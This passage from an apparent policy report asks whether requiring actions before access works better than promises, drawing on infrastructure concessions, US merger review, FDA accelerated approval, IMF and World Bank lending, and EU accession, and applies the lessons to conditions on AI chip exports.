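Governments that hand a water system or a toll road to a private operator face the same problem as the chip supplier, with much more money at stake than in a laboratory experiment. The operator gets the right to run the service and collect charges, often for decades, and in return promises to invest and to keep its prices within agreed limits.

J. Luis Guasch, an economist at the World Bank, studied more than 1,000 of these concessions, granted by governments in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000, in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). The parties renegotiated about 30 per cent of them, or about 42 per cent of those outside telecommunications.

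| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Electricity | 10% | 2.3 years |

Operators asked for 61 per cent of the renegotiations, governments for 26 per cent, and both sides sought the rest. The results mostly favoured the operators. Prices rose in 62 per cent of the renegotiations and fell in 19 per cent. Operators won delays to their promised investments in 69 per cent and had to bring investment forward in 18 per cent.

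Those investments were continuing duties, and many operators got out of them, at least for a while, soon after taking over. The government could threaten to cancel the concession, but it would then have had to run the water system itself or find another operator while households still needed water. A chip supplier is better placed to make such a threat because a cut-off does most of its damage in the recipient's country.

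Renegotiation does not prove hold-up, since currencies collapsed in several of these countries and some demand forecasts were wrong. Governments also held up operators, because an operator cannot take its pipes away.

Operators that won contracts by offering consumers the lowest price later renegotiated 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for those that won by offering the government the highest fee. A bidder that expects to renegotiate can promise a price it does not intend to keep, much as the squeezed sellers in Munich tried to recover their losses later. Selection may explain part of the gap, however, because governments used different award methods in different sectors, and water contracts were fragile for other reasons.

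Guasch also found that 17 per cent of concessions were renegotiated where a regulator existed at the time of the award, compared with 61 per cent where none did. Countries with a regulator probably had stronger institutions overall, so the regulator doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the figures are a reason to give someone the job of enforcing a deal before announcing it.

These contracts resemble compute transfers more closely than the experiments do, because a government was one of the parties, the sums were large and the duties lasted for years. But the operators worked on the government's own territory and under its law, where officials could inspect them and take back the assets. An American agency has much less power over a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen.

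### Mergers before and after closing

Congress changed the order of steps in American merger law for the reason that hold-up theory gives. Before 1976, companies could complete a merger and leave the government to sue afterwards. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the government took 17 years to separate them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait before closing.

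The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that review mergers, can use that time to demand a remedy, because the companies want to close quickly and the FTC can ask a court to stop them. Usually the companies have to sell a business or some assets to a competitor. In many cases the FTC also insists on an "upfront buyer", an approved purchaser that the companies must have under contract before they may merge. This requirement is a prior action, because a promise to look for a buyer later is not enough.

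In *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017), the agency reviewed 89 of its orders. Every sale of a complete, ongoing business maintained competition. When a merger between competitors had not yet closed, sales of selected assets succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. The content of a condition can therefore matter as much as its timing, since even with full leverage the FTC failed fairly often when it settled for less than a working business.

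A hospital merger near Chicago shows how much harder it is to remedy a merger after it closes. Evanston Northwestern Healthcare bought Highland Park Hospital in 2000, and the FTC filed its complaint in 2004. In 2007 the commissioners found that the merger had raised prices but did not force a sale, largely because the hospitals had been combined for seven years and separating them would be costly and risky. They instead ordered the hospitals to negotiate separately with insurers, a weaker remedy than the FTC could have demanded before the merger closed.

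Comparing success rates before and after closing would exaggerate the effect of timing because the cases differ from the start. Completed mergers tend to reach the FTC because they were too small to require notice or because customers have already complained. Merger control is also a poor match for a deal between states. A chip recipient can refuse an American condition and look for another supplier, whereas the FTC can get a court order against merging companies, and they cannot ask another regulator for permission to merge in the United States.

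### Drugs sold before their trials finish

Under accelerated approval, American regulators grant access first and collect part of the evidence afterwards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced it in 1992, when patients with AIDS could not wait for long trials. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measure, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

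Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, because it is already earning money and a failed trial could end those sales. Recruiting also gets harder, because patients can get the drug from their doctor without risking a placebo. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals whose confirmatory trials were incomplete. About a third of those trials had passed their original completion dates, some by many years.

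The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but the process has been slow. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawal the next year, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. After the trial, the FDA had the evidence and the legal power to act, but no quick way to use them.

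At the end of 2022, Congress changed the order by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must also report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The trial does not have to be finished, because waiting for that would defeat the purpose of early access. But the company has to design it, pay for it and start enrolling patients while the FDA can still refuse approval.

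The FDA has used the new approach to refuse early access. In March 2024 it declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because enrolment in the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. The company had to recruit more patients before it could sell the drug, and patients outside the trials had to wait.

Older cancer approvals suggest that the change could shorten delays. FDA officials reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022 that failed drugs left the market after about four years if a confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and after more than seven if not. Selection may explain some of this difference, because companies that start trials early may be better funded or more confident, and recruitment is easier for some diseases. Because trials take years, the law's effect on how soon they finish will take longer to measure than its effect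 on approvals.

Of these cases, accelerated approval is the most similar to a safety condition on compute, because the most important test comes after access. A chip supplier could similarly require the recipient to have evaluators working and monitoring running before the first shipment. But the supplier would find it harder than the FDA to enforce its conditions afterwards. A drug company needs the American market and has to obey American courts, and the FDA can stop future sales of a drug that fails its trial, whereas a foreign government that failed to test its model would still have the chips.

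## Do actions required before payment outperform promises? The IMF and World Bank record

When a government breaks a promise of reform to an international lender, it has usually spent the money already, and no court can make it carry out the reform. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have dealt with this problem in hundreds of loans since the 1980s. They have asked for reforms before payment, accepted promises to reform after payment, and paid in instalments. Their records show how each approach works with sovereign states.

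### How an IMF loan is sequenced

IMF staff and the government first agree on a programme of economic policies, which the government sets out in a letter of intent. The government then carries out any prior actions, the IMF's Executive Board approves the loan, and the first payment follows. The remaining instalments depend on periodic reviews, often every six months. The IMF distinguishes four kinds of condition.

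| Condition | When it is due | What happens if the government misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action, such as raising electricity prices | Before the Board approves the loan or completes a review | The Board does not approve the loan or complete the review |
| Quantitative performance criterion, such as a limit on government borrowing | On test dates during the programme | The government needs a waiver from the Board |
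| Indicative target, a more flexible numerical goal | During the programme | No waiver is needed, but the Board takes the miss into account |
| Structural benchmark, such as a new law on state-owned companies | By a deadline during the programme | No waiver is needed, but the Board takes the miss into account |

The Board can grant a waiver if it thinks the programme will still succeed, for instance because the government missed the target narrowly or is already correcting the problem. Waivers are sensible when a drought or a war has upset the plan. But a government that expects a waiver has less reason to meet the target. In the earlier tranche example, this corresponds to a lower *p*, the chance that the lender withholds the remaining money.

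An IMF programme therefore combines staged access with conditions set in advance, and the Board can ask for new prior actions at each review until the last payment.

### Access on a country's record

The IMF's Flexible Credit Line works almost the other way round. The IMF created it in 2009 for countries with strong economies and a record of good policy. A country that qualifies can draw the whole sum at once and has no reforms to complete before or after. Mexico was the first to qualify, with a line of about $47 billion, and treated it as insurance. Poland, Colombia, Chile, Peru and Morocco have also qualified.

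Approval for a credit line lasts one or two years, and the IMF reviews two-year lines halfway through. Colombia drew about $5.4 billion from an earlier line in 2020. In April 2025, after Colombia's public finances had worsened, the IMF suspended its access to a newer line of about $8.1 billion until the IMF completed a new review. The IMF could withhold the money Colombia had not yet drawn, but the suspension did not affect the money already spent.

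A chip supplier could treat a few trusted countries in the same way, granting them a licence that requires no new promises and setting a date to review their record. But their good conduct would be weak evidence about whether the order of steps matters, because the supplier would have chosen countries that were likely to behave well under any arrangement.

### How many promises governments keep

*Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, a 2007 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined more than 7,000 conditions in 216 programmes approved between 1995 and 2004. Governments met only about half of the conditions on time. Meeting them was only weakly linked to later progress in the same policy area, partly because many conditions required little. Over 40 per cent called for preliminary steps such as a plan or a draft law.

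The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) reported better results. It covered 133 programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Governments met about 90 per cent of the quantitative performance criteria. They met 82 per cent of the structural conditions, on time or late, up from 76 per cent in the previous review. The structural figures exclude prior actions, so they measure how well governments kept their promises about reform.

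The reported compliance rates are also too high, because the IMF's database has no results for reviews that the Board never completed. When a programme broke down for good, the conditions that the government was failing to meet dropped out of the count. If a fifth of all conditions belonged to such reviews and governments met only half of those conditions, the true rate would be about 76 per cent. The IMF found that more programmes were going off track than before, so part of the improvement since the previous review may come from these missing results.

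Governments complied better with undemanding conditions than with demanding ones. The IMF also often relaxed conditions, so a condition can count as met after it has been made easier. Under a 2015 loan to Serbia, several ambitious conditions on restructuring state-owned companies were delayed or replaced by a series of easier steps, because the government lacked capacity or faced resistance from vested interests.

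The same review contains a rough test of whether formal penalties make a difference. Until 2009 the IMF could make a structural reform a performance criterion, so a government that missed it needed a waiver. The IMF then dropped the waiver requirement for structural reforms and began to judge them as part of each program review. Its staff ran a regression and found that the change had no effect on implementation. If waivers had been easy to get, though, removing the requirement would have changed little. Richer countries and those with better regulators kept more of their promises.

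### Why promises to the World Bank failed

The World Bank began lending in return for policy reform in 1980. Its "adjustment loans" typically paid one tranche at the start and the rest as the government carried out further reforms. The economist Paul Collier wrote in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) that Kenya's government sold the same agricultural reform to the Bank four times over 15 years and reversed it each time after receiving the money.

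Kenya had reason to undo its reforms, since it could be paid for them again. Jakob Svensson, an economist who had worked at the Bank, offered an explanation for why the Bank kept paying in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003). Aid agencies usually set aside money for each country in advance. When a government fails to reform, the agency must either pay anyway or leave the money unspent, and it has little use for unspent money. Svensson found no clear link between how much the Bank paid out on adjustment loans and how far the borrower had reformed.

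Suppose, for illustration, that an agency assigns a value of 10 to paying a government that has reformed, 4 to paying one that has not, and 1 to leaving the money in its budget. If the government fails to reform, the agency still prefers paying to withholding, so it pays. The government can predict this, so the money gives it no reason to reform.

Svensson proposed that the agency set aside one sum for a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. The agency could then give money withheld from one government to another. If another country has reformed, the agency gets 10 by moving the money and 4 by leaving it where it is, which makes its threat to withhold money credible. Comparing the countries also helps the agency tell excuses from bad luck. For example, if a fall in coffee prices hurt all of them but only one abandoned its reforms, coffee prices probably weren't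 the reason.

This idea suits chips while they are scarce, because a supplier can sell a withheld batch to someone else. But a fixed national allowance, like the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement, works more like the Bank's country budgets. A supplier that pooled the chips for several countries and released more to those with the best security records would lose less by refusing any one of them.

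The Bank chose a different remedy in 2004, when it replaced adjustment lending with "development policy lending". This usually splits a reform programme into a series of separate loans. For each loan, the government first completes a short list of prior actions, and the Bank then approves the loan and pays it all at once. The loan papers also list the actions the Bank expects to require before the next loan, and the Bank can revise this list as circumstances change. The average number of conditions per loan fell from more than 35 in the late 1980s to about a dozen in 2005.

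Under this system, the Bank no longer has to decide whether to punish a broken promise halfway through a loan. But it still has a reason to lend, and it can act on that reason when it sets the conditions, by choosing prior actions that are easy or that the government has already taken. Weak conditions like these are harder for an outsider to spot than a missed deadline.

### Evidence for prior actions

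A simple comparison of programmes with and without prior actions would understate the effect of prior actions. The IMF demands them most often from governments that have broken promises before, and these governments are more likely to break promises again.

In *The Incidence and Effectiveness of Prior Actions in IMF-supported Programs* (2006), IMF economists Ramakrishnan and Thomas found that, after accounting for each country's track record, programmes with prior actions had better compliance with other structural conditions. The link was clearer in the IMF's general lending than in its cheap loans for poor countries.

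Ramakrishnan and Thomas found that medium-term economic growth was higher when more of a programme's prior actions came at the start and fewer came at later reviews. The total number of prior actions had no statistically significant effect on growth. They interpreted their results as evidence of screening, meaning that prior actions helped separate governments willing to reform from those that were not.

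Screening can greatly raise compliance while changing very few governments' behaviour. Suppose any government that carries out a reform loses political support it values at 40, the loan is worth 25 to it, and breaking a promise carries no penalty. Governments differ in how much they want the reform for its own sake.

| Government | Value it puts on the reform | If it can promise the reform and be paid first | If it must reform before payment |
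|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 50 | Takes the money and reforms | Reforms and takes the money |
| Wavering | 30 | Takes the money and does not reform | Reforms and takes the money |
| Reluctant | 0 | Takes the money and does not reform | Turns down the loan |

The wavering government would lose 10 by reforming, so it does not reform once it has the money. If it has to reform first, the loan more than covers that loss, so it does. The convinced government reforms either way, and the reluctant one never does.

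Suppose that 60 out of 100 governments are convinced, 10 are wavering and 30 are reluctant. If the lender accepts promises, it pays all 100 and 60 of them reform. If it insists on prior actions, it pays 70 and all 70 reform. The compliance rate among paid governments rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but only ten more governments reform.

Those ten would disappoint a lender that wants to spread good policies. A chip supplier would have more reason to be pleased, because it would also have kept its chips from 30 governments that would have broken their word. Prior actions would therefore be worth requiring for security even if they never changed a government's mind.

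Actions required before payment screen out reluctant governments well only if most of the reform's cost falls before the money arrives. Suppose the loan is worth 25 to a reluctant government, and the reform costs it 10 before payment and 30 afterwards. The government can complete the early steps, collect the loan and then cancel the reform. A reluctant government that desperately needs the money is also hard to screen out. If the loan were worth 60 to it, it would bear the full cost of 40 to get the loan, and the lender could not tell it apart from a government that wanted the reform.

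### The recipient's own interest

Many researchers on lending think very few governments are wavering. Tony Killick, a British development economist, examined 21 countries in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998). He concluded that governments carried out reforms when domestic politics favoured them. When the lender's wishes conflicted with a government's own aims, the government usually followed its own aims, because the rewards on offer were too small and lenders seldom punished failure to comply.

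Economists and lenders call a government's own commitment to a reform "ownership". A government that owns a reform has reasons to keep it after the last payment, when the lender has nothing left to withhold. It also has reasons to make the reform work, and no list of conditions can specify everything that requires. On this view, a lender should focus on choosing which governments to lend to.

Dollar and Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000) tested the idea on about 220 World Bank reform programmes that the Bank's evaluation department had rated as successes or failures. A few facts about each country's politics, such as whether its government was elected and how long it had been in power, correctly predicted the outcome about three times out of four.

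Dollar and Svensson then looked at factors the Bank controlled, including the number of conditions and the staff time it spent preparing and supervising each loan. The Bank may work harder on loans that are in trouble, which would make its efforts look useless or even harmful. After allowing for this, they found no evidence that any of these factors affected the result. They concluded that the Bank's job was to identify reformers rather than try to create them.

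IMF programmes gave similar results. *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2003) studied 170 programmes that the IMF approved between 1992 and 1998. It measured, among other things, whether a programme broke down permanently, how many conditions the government met and how much of the loan the IMF paid out. Programmes did worse where special interests were strong in parliament, the government was divided or unstable, or the civil service was weak. The IMF's effort and the extent and structure of its conditions made no material difference.

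Evaluators inside the institutions have reached a similar view. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office wrote in 2003 that political commitment to the main policy changes is "often much more important than the extent and structure of specific policy conditions". The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of the development banks' evaluation offices, lists country ownership as one of the necessary ingredients of policy-based lending. In *IMF Conditionality* (2009), Axel Dreher reviewed the research and found no empirical evidence that conditions made a programme more likely to succeed.

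These findings seriously challenge the expectation that a well-designed contract will produce good conduct. But most of the data come from the 1980s and 1990s, when the lenders often paid whether or not the borrower complied, and in the bargaining model, conditions have no effect when *p* is close to zero. Dollar and Svensson counted the conditions but not how many the government had to complete before payment, so Ramakrishnan and Thomas could still be right about order.

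Ownership is also hard to recognise in advance. Every government that wants a loan says it believes in the reforms, and predictions based on the political facts in Dollar and Svensson's study were wrong about a quarter of the time. A prior action is one way to check, because a government that has already carried out a reform has given better evidence of its intentions than one that has signed a letter. Someone who accepts the ownership argument can therefore still prefer prior actions to promises.

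By this argument, the order of steps matters most for compute conditions on which the supplier's and recipient's interests diverge. A data centre operator wants to protect its own model weights from theft, so the supplier would probably get that security under any sequence. Few operators would choose to turn away paying Chinese customers, so the order matters more for a condition that requires them to.

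### Pakistan, Ghana and Sri Lanka

Recent IMF programmes allow a comparison of promises and prior actions within a single country, which removes much of the selection problem. Pakistan agreed a 37-month loan of about $7 billion in 2024, after more than twenty earlier IMF programmes. At the second review, in late 2025, the IMF recorded 11 important slippages, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. It turned two further slippages, both serious and repeated, into prior actions, so its Board would not approve the next payment until Pakistan had dealt with them. Pakistan then met both prior actions, one of which concerned the publication of a report on corruption and the quality of government.

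The same government missed these measures when they were promises and completed them when they were prior actions, so neither its general attitude to reform nor its competence explains the change. This is probably the best evidence in the recent record that order can matter. But publishing a report is a single, quick act that is hard to undo. The IMF may also choose to turn missed conditions into prior actions when it expects the government to be able to meet them. The 2018 review found that only a small share of missed structural conditions became prior actions.

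Pakistan has made slower progress on requiring civil servants to disclose their assets. The commitment dates from May 2024, and Dawn reports that Pakistan missed the deadline twice. Parliament has since changed the law, but disclosure was still a structural benchmark in December 2025. A prior action could have made Pakistan change the law sooner, but it could not have shown that thousands of officials would file honest declarations every year.

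Pakistan's finance ministry insisted that many of the IMF's supposedly new conditions came from reforms the country had already begun. It may have been right about some, such as deregulating the sugar industry. But a government has an interest in telling its voters that foreigners are not giving it orders, so its claim that reforms were its own idea is weak evidence.

In October 2026 IMF staff and Pakistan agreed on the fourth review, according to the IMF (2026). Subject to the Board's approval, Pakistan would receive about $1.2 billion, including money from a related climate loan. By then its foreign reserves had risen to about $21.5 billion and it could borrow from private investors again. A successful programme gives the borrower better alternatives to the lender's money, so the lender has less influence over the remaining reforms. A chip recipient that used its first American chips to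 build up its own industry could become less dependent in the same way.

Ghana fits the ownership argument better. Its programme went badly in 2024, when the government ran up large unpaid bills before the December election, which the opposition won. The new government cut spending and revived delayed reforms. When the IMF completed the fifth review and released about $385 million, it credited the recovery partly to the authorities' "strong program ownership" and partly to favourable conditions abroad, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Performance improved after the government changed, though much of the loan's design stayed the same. The new government also needed the next payment, so it had a financial reason to reform as well as its own commitment.

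That payment brought Ghana's total to $2.8 billion out of $3 billion, which left the IMF with little more to withhold. In 2026 Ghana asked for a three-year Policy Coordination Instrument to follow, according to *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Staff Completes the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Under this arrangement the IMF keeps reviewing a country's policies but lends it nothing. Governments sign up because a good review reassures investors. A respected public inspection could similarly give a chip recipient a reason to keep its promises after the last delivery, if its customers or lenders cared about the result.

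Sri Lanka shows both the strength of prior actions and their main weakness. IMF staff and the government reached an agreement on 9 April 2026, but Sri Lanka had to complete several prior actions before the Board's decision (Daily FT, *IMF says Board to consider SL review within weeks*, 2026). It had to raise fuel and electricity prices enough to cover their cost. It did so, and the Board released about $695 million on 27 May (IMF, 2026).

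Sri Lanka completed everything the IMF required before payment but broke two of its continuing promises. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *IMF Executive Board Completes the Combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* records that the country fell behind on payments abroad and added restrictions on imports, both of which it had promised not to do. The IMF's Board paid anyway, perhaps with good reason, because a war in the Middle East was disrupting the economy and Sri Lanka had met all its other numerical targets for the end of 2025.

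The IMF had already made cost-covering electricity prices a prior action in 2025, after Sri Lanka cut its tariffs too far. The government raised them and the IMF paid, but a year later the IMF had to set the condition again. Rising fuel costs explain at least part of this second lapse, so the case differs from Kenya's, where the government was paid repeatedly for the same reform. But completing the prior action once did not ensure that prices would keep covering costs. Electricity prices had to change whenever fuel prices did, so in practice the condition was a continuing duty.

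Richer countries also undo reforms. The 2018 review notes that Greece and Portugal reversed some changes to their labour laws even before their programmes ended. Only while payments remain can a lender require a country to restore the reform before receiving the next one, as happened in Sri Lanka.

### How much to ask for at the start

Even if prior actions work better than promises, the IMF's recent experience suggests some limits to requiring everything in advance. Pakistan's current loan carried 75 conditions in its first year and a half, according to Dawn's *The lender that governs*. This is about 50 a year, compared with an average of around 10 a year in programmes between 2008 and 2010. An earlier Pakistani loan, from 2013 to 2016, had 82 conditions.

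A long list of conditions makes it easier for a government to meet the easy ones and claim credit for doing so. The IMF's evaluation office found in 2003 that conditions on structural reform often had no clear order of priority, and that meeting some of them was often enough for lending to continue. A short list of essential prior actions makes it harder for the borrower to do this and for the lender to justify paying anyway.

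The IMF's Board concluded its latest review of programme design and conditionality on 14 September 2026, according to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*. The IMF had planned to cover 132 programmes that the Board approved between 2018 and 2024, according to its presentation *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The reported conclusions bear on prior actions only indirectly. Directors wanted programmes to avoid excessive conditions, concentrate on essential measures and sequence larger reforms carefully. The IMF will also assess programmes more systematically when they end, which should make later reversals easier to see.

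Most directors supported making budget cuts sooner where they were necessary and feasible, but several objected to recommending this in general, especially for poor or unstable countries. The charity Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) called early cuts "failed shock therapy" that would leave ordinary people to suffer the consequences. Early cuts differ from prior actions because a government can make the cuts soon after the first payment, but both impose hardship on the borrower when it has the least money.

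A lender can therefore ask for so much in advance that only rich or desperate governments accept, and those are not the governments it most wants to select. In compute deals, a start-up in a small country may be willing to meet strict security standards but unable to pay for them until its data centre earns money. Refusing to ship anything until the full security system was running would exclude that start-up because it was poor, while a richer, less trustworthy company could pass.

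### Softer terms for allies

The bargaining model and the ownership argument both assume that the lender wants its conditions met, but its most powerful members may have other priorities. The IMF's Board represents its member governments, and the United States and other rich countries hold a large share of the votes. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), the political scientist Randall Stone examined monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on countries that had influence with rich patrons, which he measured by American aid, membership of organisations linked to former colonial powers, and votes at the United Nations.

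Political favour also affects the initial terms. In *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007), Dreher and Nathan Jensen studied the letters of intent of 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. Countries that voted more often with the United States at the United Nations received fewer conditions, especially before elections.

Allies may need fewer conditions because their policies are better. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland address this problem in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) by studying temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten countries hold these seats for two-year terms, and in some regions countries largely take turns. Joining the Council makes a country's vote more valuable to the major powers without suddenly improving its economy. Across up to 314 IMF loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Security Council members received about 30 per cent fewer conditions than other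 countries.

The pattern seems to have lasted. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief written for the 2026 review, reports that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans and face less stringent conditions. Christopher Kilby's *The Political Economy of Conditionality* (2009) found that World Bank payments depended less on economic performance when the borrower was friendly with the United States.

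This evidence weakens part of the case for settling conditions first. Stone's results concern enforcement after a loan has begun, when we would expect a supplier to have lost some of its resolve, but the Security Council results concern the terms, which the IMF sets while it still holds all the money. A patron that wants a favour from the recipient can lower *q*, the chance that the supplier would refuse access, as easily as it can lower *p*.

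Prior actions make such favours more visible. If a lender has publicly made payment conditional on a particular law, it can pay an ally that hasn't passed the law only by dropping the requirement or openly breaking it. But it can overlook a broken promise without announcing anything. The IMF publishes its conditions and, in most cases, its reports on whether governments met them, which made Stone's and Dreher's research possible. American chip licences and their conditions are usually confidential, so favouritism there would be harder to measure.

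## Does compliance last after the main reward is granted? The EU accession record

When a borrower breaks its promises, the IMF can usually offer another payment or loan as an incentive to comply. The European Union (EU) grants its main reward, membership, only once and has no procedure for taking it back. Thirteen countries, eleven of them formerly communist, have joined since 2004 after spending years changing their laws to qualify. They provide two decades of evidence on whether governments keep meeting conditions after getting what they wanted.

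### From application to entry

EU governments agreed the basic criteria for membership in Copenhagen in 1993. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and minority rights; a market economy that can withstand competition; and the ability to apply EU law. Negotiators divide that law into chapters, now 35, on subjects from taxation to fisheries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks the candidate's laws and sets benchmarks, and every member state has to agree before a chapter opens or closes.

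The EU closes chapters provisionally, so it can reopen one if the candidate undoes its reforms. Montenegro, the candidate closest to joining, provisionally closed two more chapters in November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). After the last chapter closes, the European Parliament gives its consent, the two sides sign an accession treaty, and the candidate and every member state ratify it. Many of the conditions therefore work like prior actions in lending. But the duties to apply EU law and keep the courts independent continue indefinitely after accession.

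A member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, but the others cannot expel it. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty they can suspend its vote, but first every other government has to agree that it is committing a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values. If each of the other 26 governments were 95 per cent likely to agree, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 26 per cent, and one reliable ally would reduce it to zero. A member can also veto some EU decisions, including those on foreign policy and tax, and can use that power to bargain over its own punishment.

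### When conditions work before entry

In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) drew on case studies of how central and eastern European candidates adopted EU rules. They found that an "external incentives model" best explained the results. In this model, a government adopts a rule when the reward outweighs the political harm of adopting it. Conditions work better when they are clear, when the reward is large and comes soon, and when few powerful people at home stand to lose. The government also has to believe that the EU will admit it if it complies and keep it out if it doesn't.

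The bargaining model used earlier for chips covered the threat but assumed the promise would be kept. Take an invented example that includes both, in which membership is worth 100 to a candidate. The candidate will give up at most 100 times the amount by which a reform raises its chance of entry to make that reform.

| Situation | Chance of entry if it reforms | Chance of entry if it does not | Highest cost it will accept |
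|---|---|---|---|
| Firm offer, no date set | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| Candidate doubts the offer | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Entry date fixed | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Already a member | 100% | 100% | 0 |

North Macedonia had good reason to doubt the EU's offer of membership. It changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece, but France and then Bulgaria blocked the start of its entry talks. A chip buyer that expects new demands after every concession has a similar reason to stop conceding.

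The same offer can fail with one government and succeed with the next because complying is politically riskier for some governments than for others. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of eastern candidates because its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, was undermining democratic rules. Mečiar did not stop, since doing so would have weakened his hold on power. After he lost office in 1998, a new government carried out reforms quickly enough for Slovakia to join the EU alongside its neighbours.

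*Compliance in the EU enlargement process* (Steunenberg and Dimitrova, 2007) models accession negotiations as a bargaining game to study the effect of fixing an entry date. A candidate that does not know when it will join has a reason to keep reforming, because stalling might delay its entry. Once it knows the final date, it has an incentive to stop. Steunenberg and Dimitrova found that the EU's influence then falls sharply and that the EU accepts the reforms as they stand. They think the EU splits the process into stages with separate conditions partly to keep candidates unsure of the date.

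The 2004 enlargement fits this account. In December 2002, EU leaders agreed to admit ten countries. In November 2003, the Commission still found 39 areas in which a country was so far behind that it needed to act immediately, nine of them in Poland. All ten countries joined on time. The 39 areas were a small share of what the Commission had checked, so admitting the countries anyway may have been sensible, but the candidates had also learned that gaps would not delay their entry.

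Croatia went further. Three days before it joined in July 2013, when its entry was already certain, its parliament restricted the use of the European arrest warrant, a change that protected a former intelligence chief wanted in Germany over a murder. The EU could no longer withhold membership, so the Commission threatened to use a safeguard clause in Croatia's accession treaty to hold up some EU money. Croatia then changed the law back with effect from January 2014 and handed the suspect over.

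A chip supplier takes a similar risk if it announces a delivery date before the recipient has finished its security work. But anyone building a data centre needs a date to plan around.

### The first years of membership

Many researchers expected compliance to decline after entry. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later recalled worrying that candidates had often adopted rules superficially, and that implementation would stop or be reversed. *After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) tested this prediction with data on infringements of EU law. During their first four years of membership, virtually all the new members complied better than virtually all the old ones.

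The new members also caught up on legislation. EU directives take effect only after each country writes them into national law. In 2004, the ten newcomers had on average not yet adopted 14 per cent of the directives they should have, and the slowest had not adopted 40 per cent. By 2007 they had a smaller backlog than the older members. Some of the early gap was probably late paperwork, but governments that had lost interest in EU rules after joining would not have closed it.

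Börzel and Sedelmeier compared all four rounds of EU enlargement, from the first in the 1970s to the eastern one in the 2000s. In three of them, new members complied better than existing ones. Only the southern enlargement of the 1980s (Greece, Spain and Portugal) led to a substantial increase in violations. Those countries did much of their legal adjustment after joining, whereas the eastern candidates had to do most of theirs before. Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute the eastern countries' good record partly to the conditions they had to meet before entry.

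This is some of the best evidence that the order of steps can have a lasting effect, although it compares only a few groups of countries in different decades. The first newcomers, including Britain and Denmark, also complied well without anything like the eastern programme, so good compliance does not require demanding conditions before entry.

Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after Conditionality*, considers how the pressure put on countries before accession could still affect their compliance afterwards. To get through the negotiations, governments had set up offices and procedures for passing EU law quickly, and these remained. Officials who had spent years trying to satisfy the EU may also have come to see compliance as proper behaviour for a member. Something similar could happen in a data centre that has to hire a compliance team before its chips arrive. It would have to pay the team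 whether or not they screened customers, so screening each customer would add little cost.

But passing a law is easier than enforcing it. The political scientists Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia usually adopted EU labour rules on paper and then failed to apply them properly, much as Ireland and Italy did. Infringement figures may not reflect this, because the Commission can quickly see when a country has not passed a law but relies largely on complaints to learn that employers are ignoring one.

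Research on the quality of government was less favourable than research on legislation. *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) found no systematic evidence that Bulgaria and Romania had abandoned their reforms since joining, though new reforms had slowed. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (Kartal, 2016) used data on 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012 and found that the vast majority of those in the EU had substantial reversals in controlling corruption. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Levitz and Pop-Eleches had only a few years of membership to examine, and Kartal concentrated on corruption, where change threatens the income of people in power.

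In 2007, Mungiu-Pippidi wrote in *Is East-Central Europe Backsliding?* that the EU's influence had "vanished like a short-term anesthetic" the day after accession. That was too strong for product standards and labour directives, but closer to the truth for how politicians behaved.

### The courts in Hungary and Poland

The worst reversals came too late for these early studies to detect. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, six years after entry, and the Law and Justice party took power in Poland in 2015, eleven years after. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1. Between 2010 and 2020, Poland's score fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 and Hungary's from about 0.7 to below 0.4.

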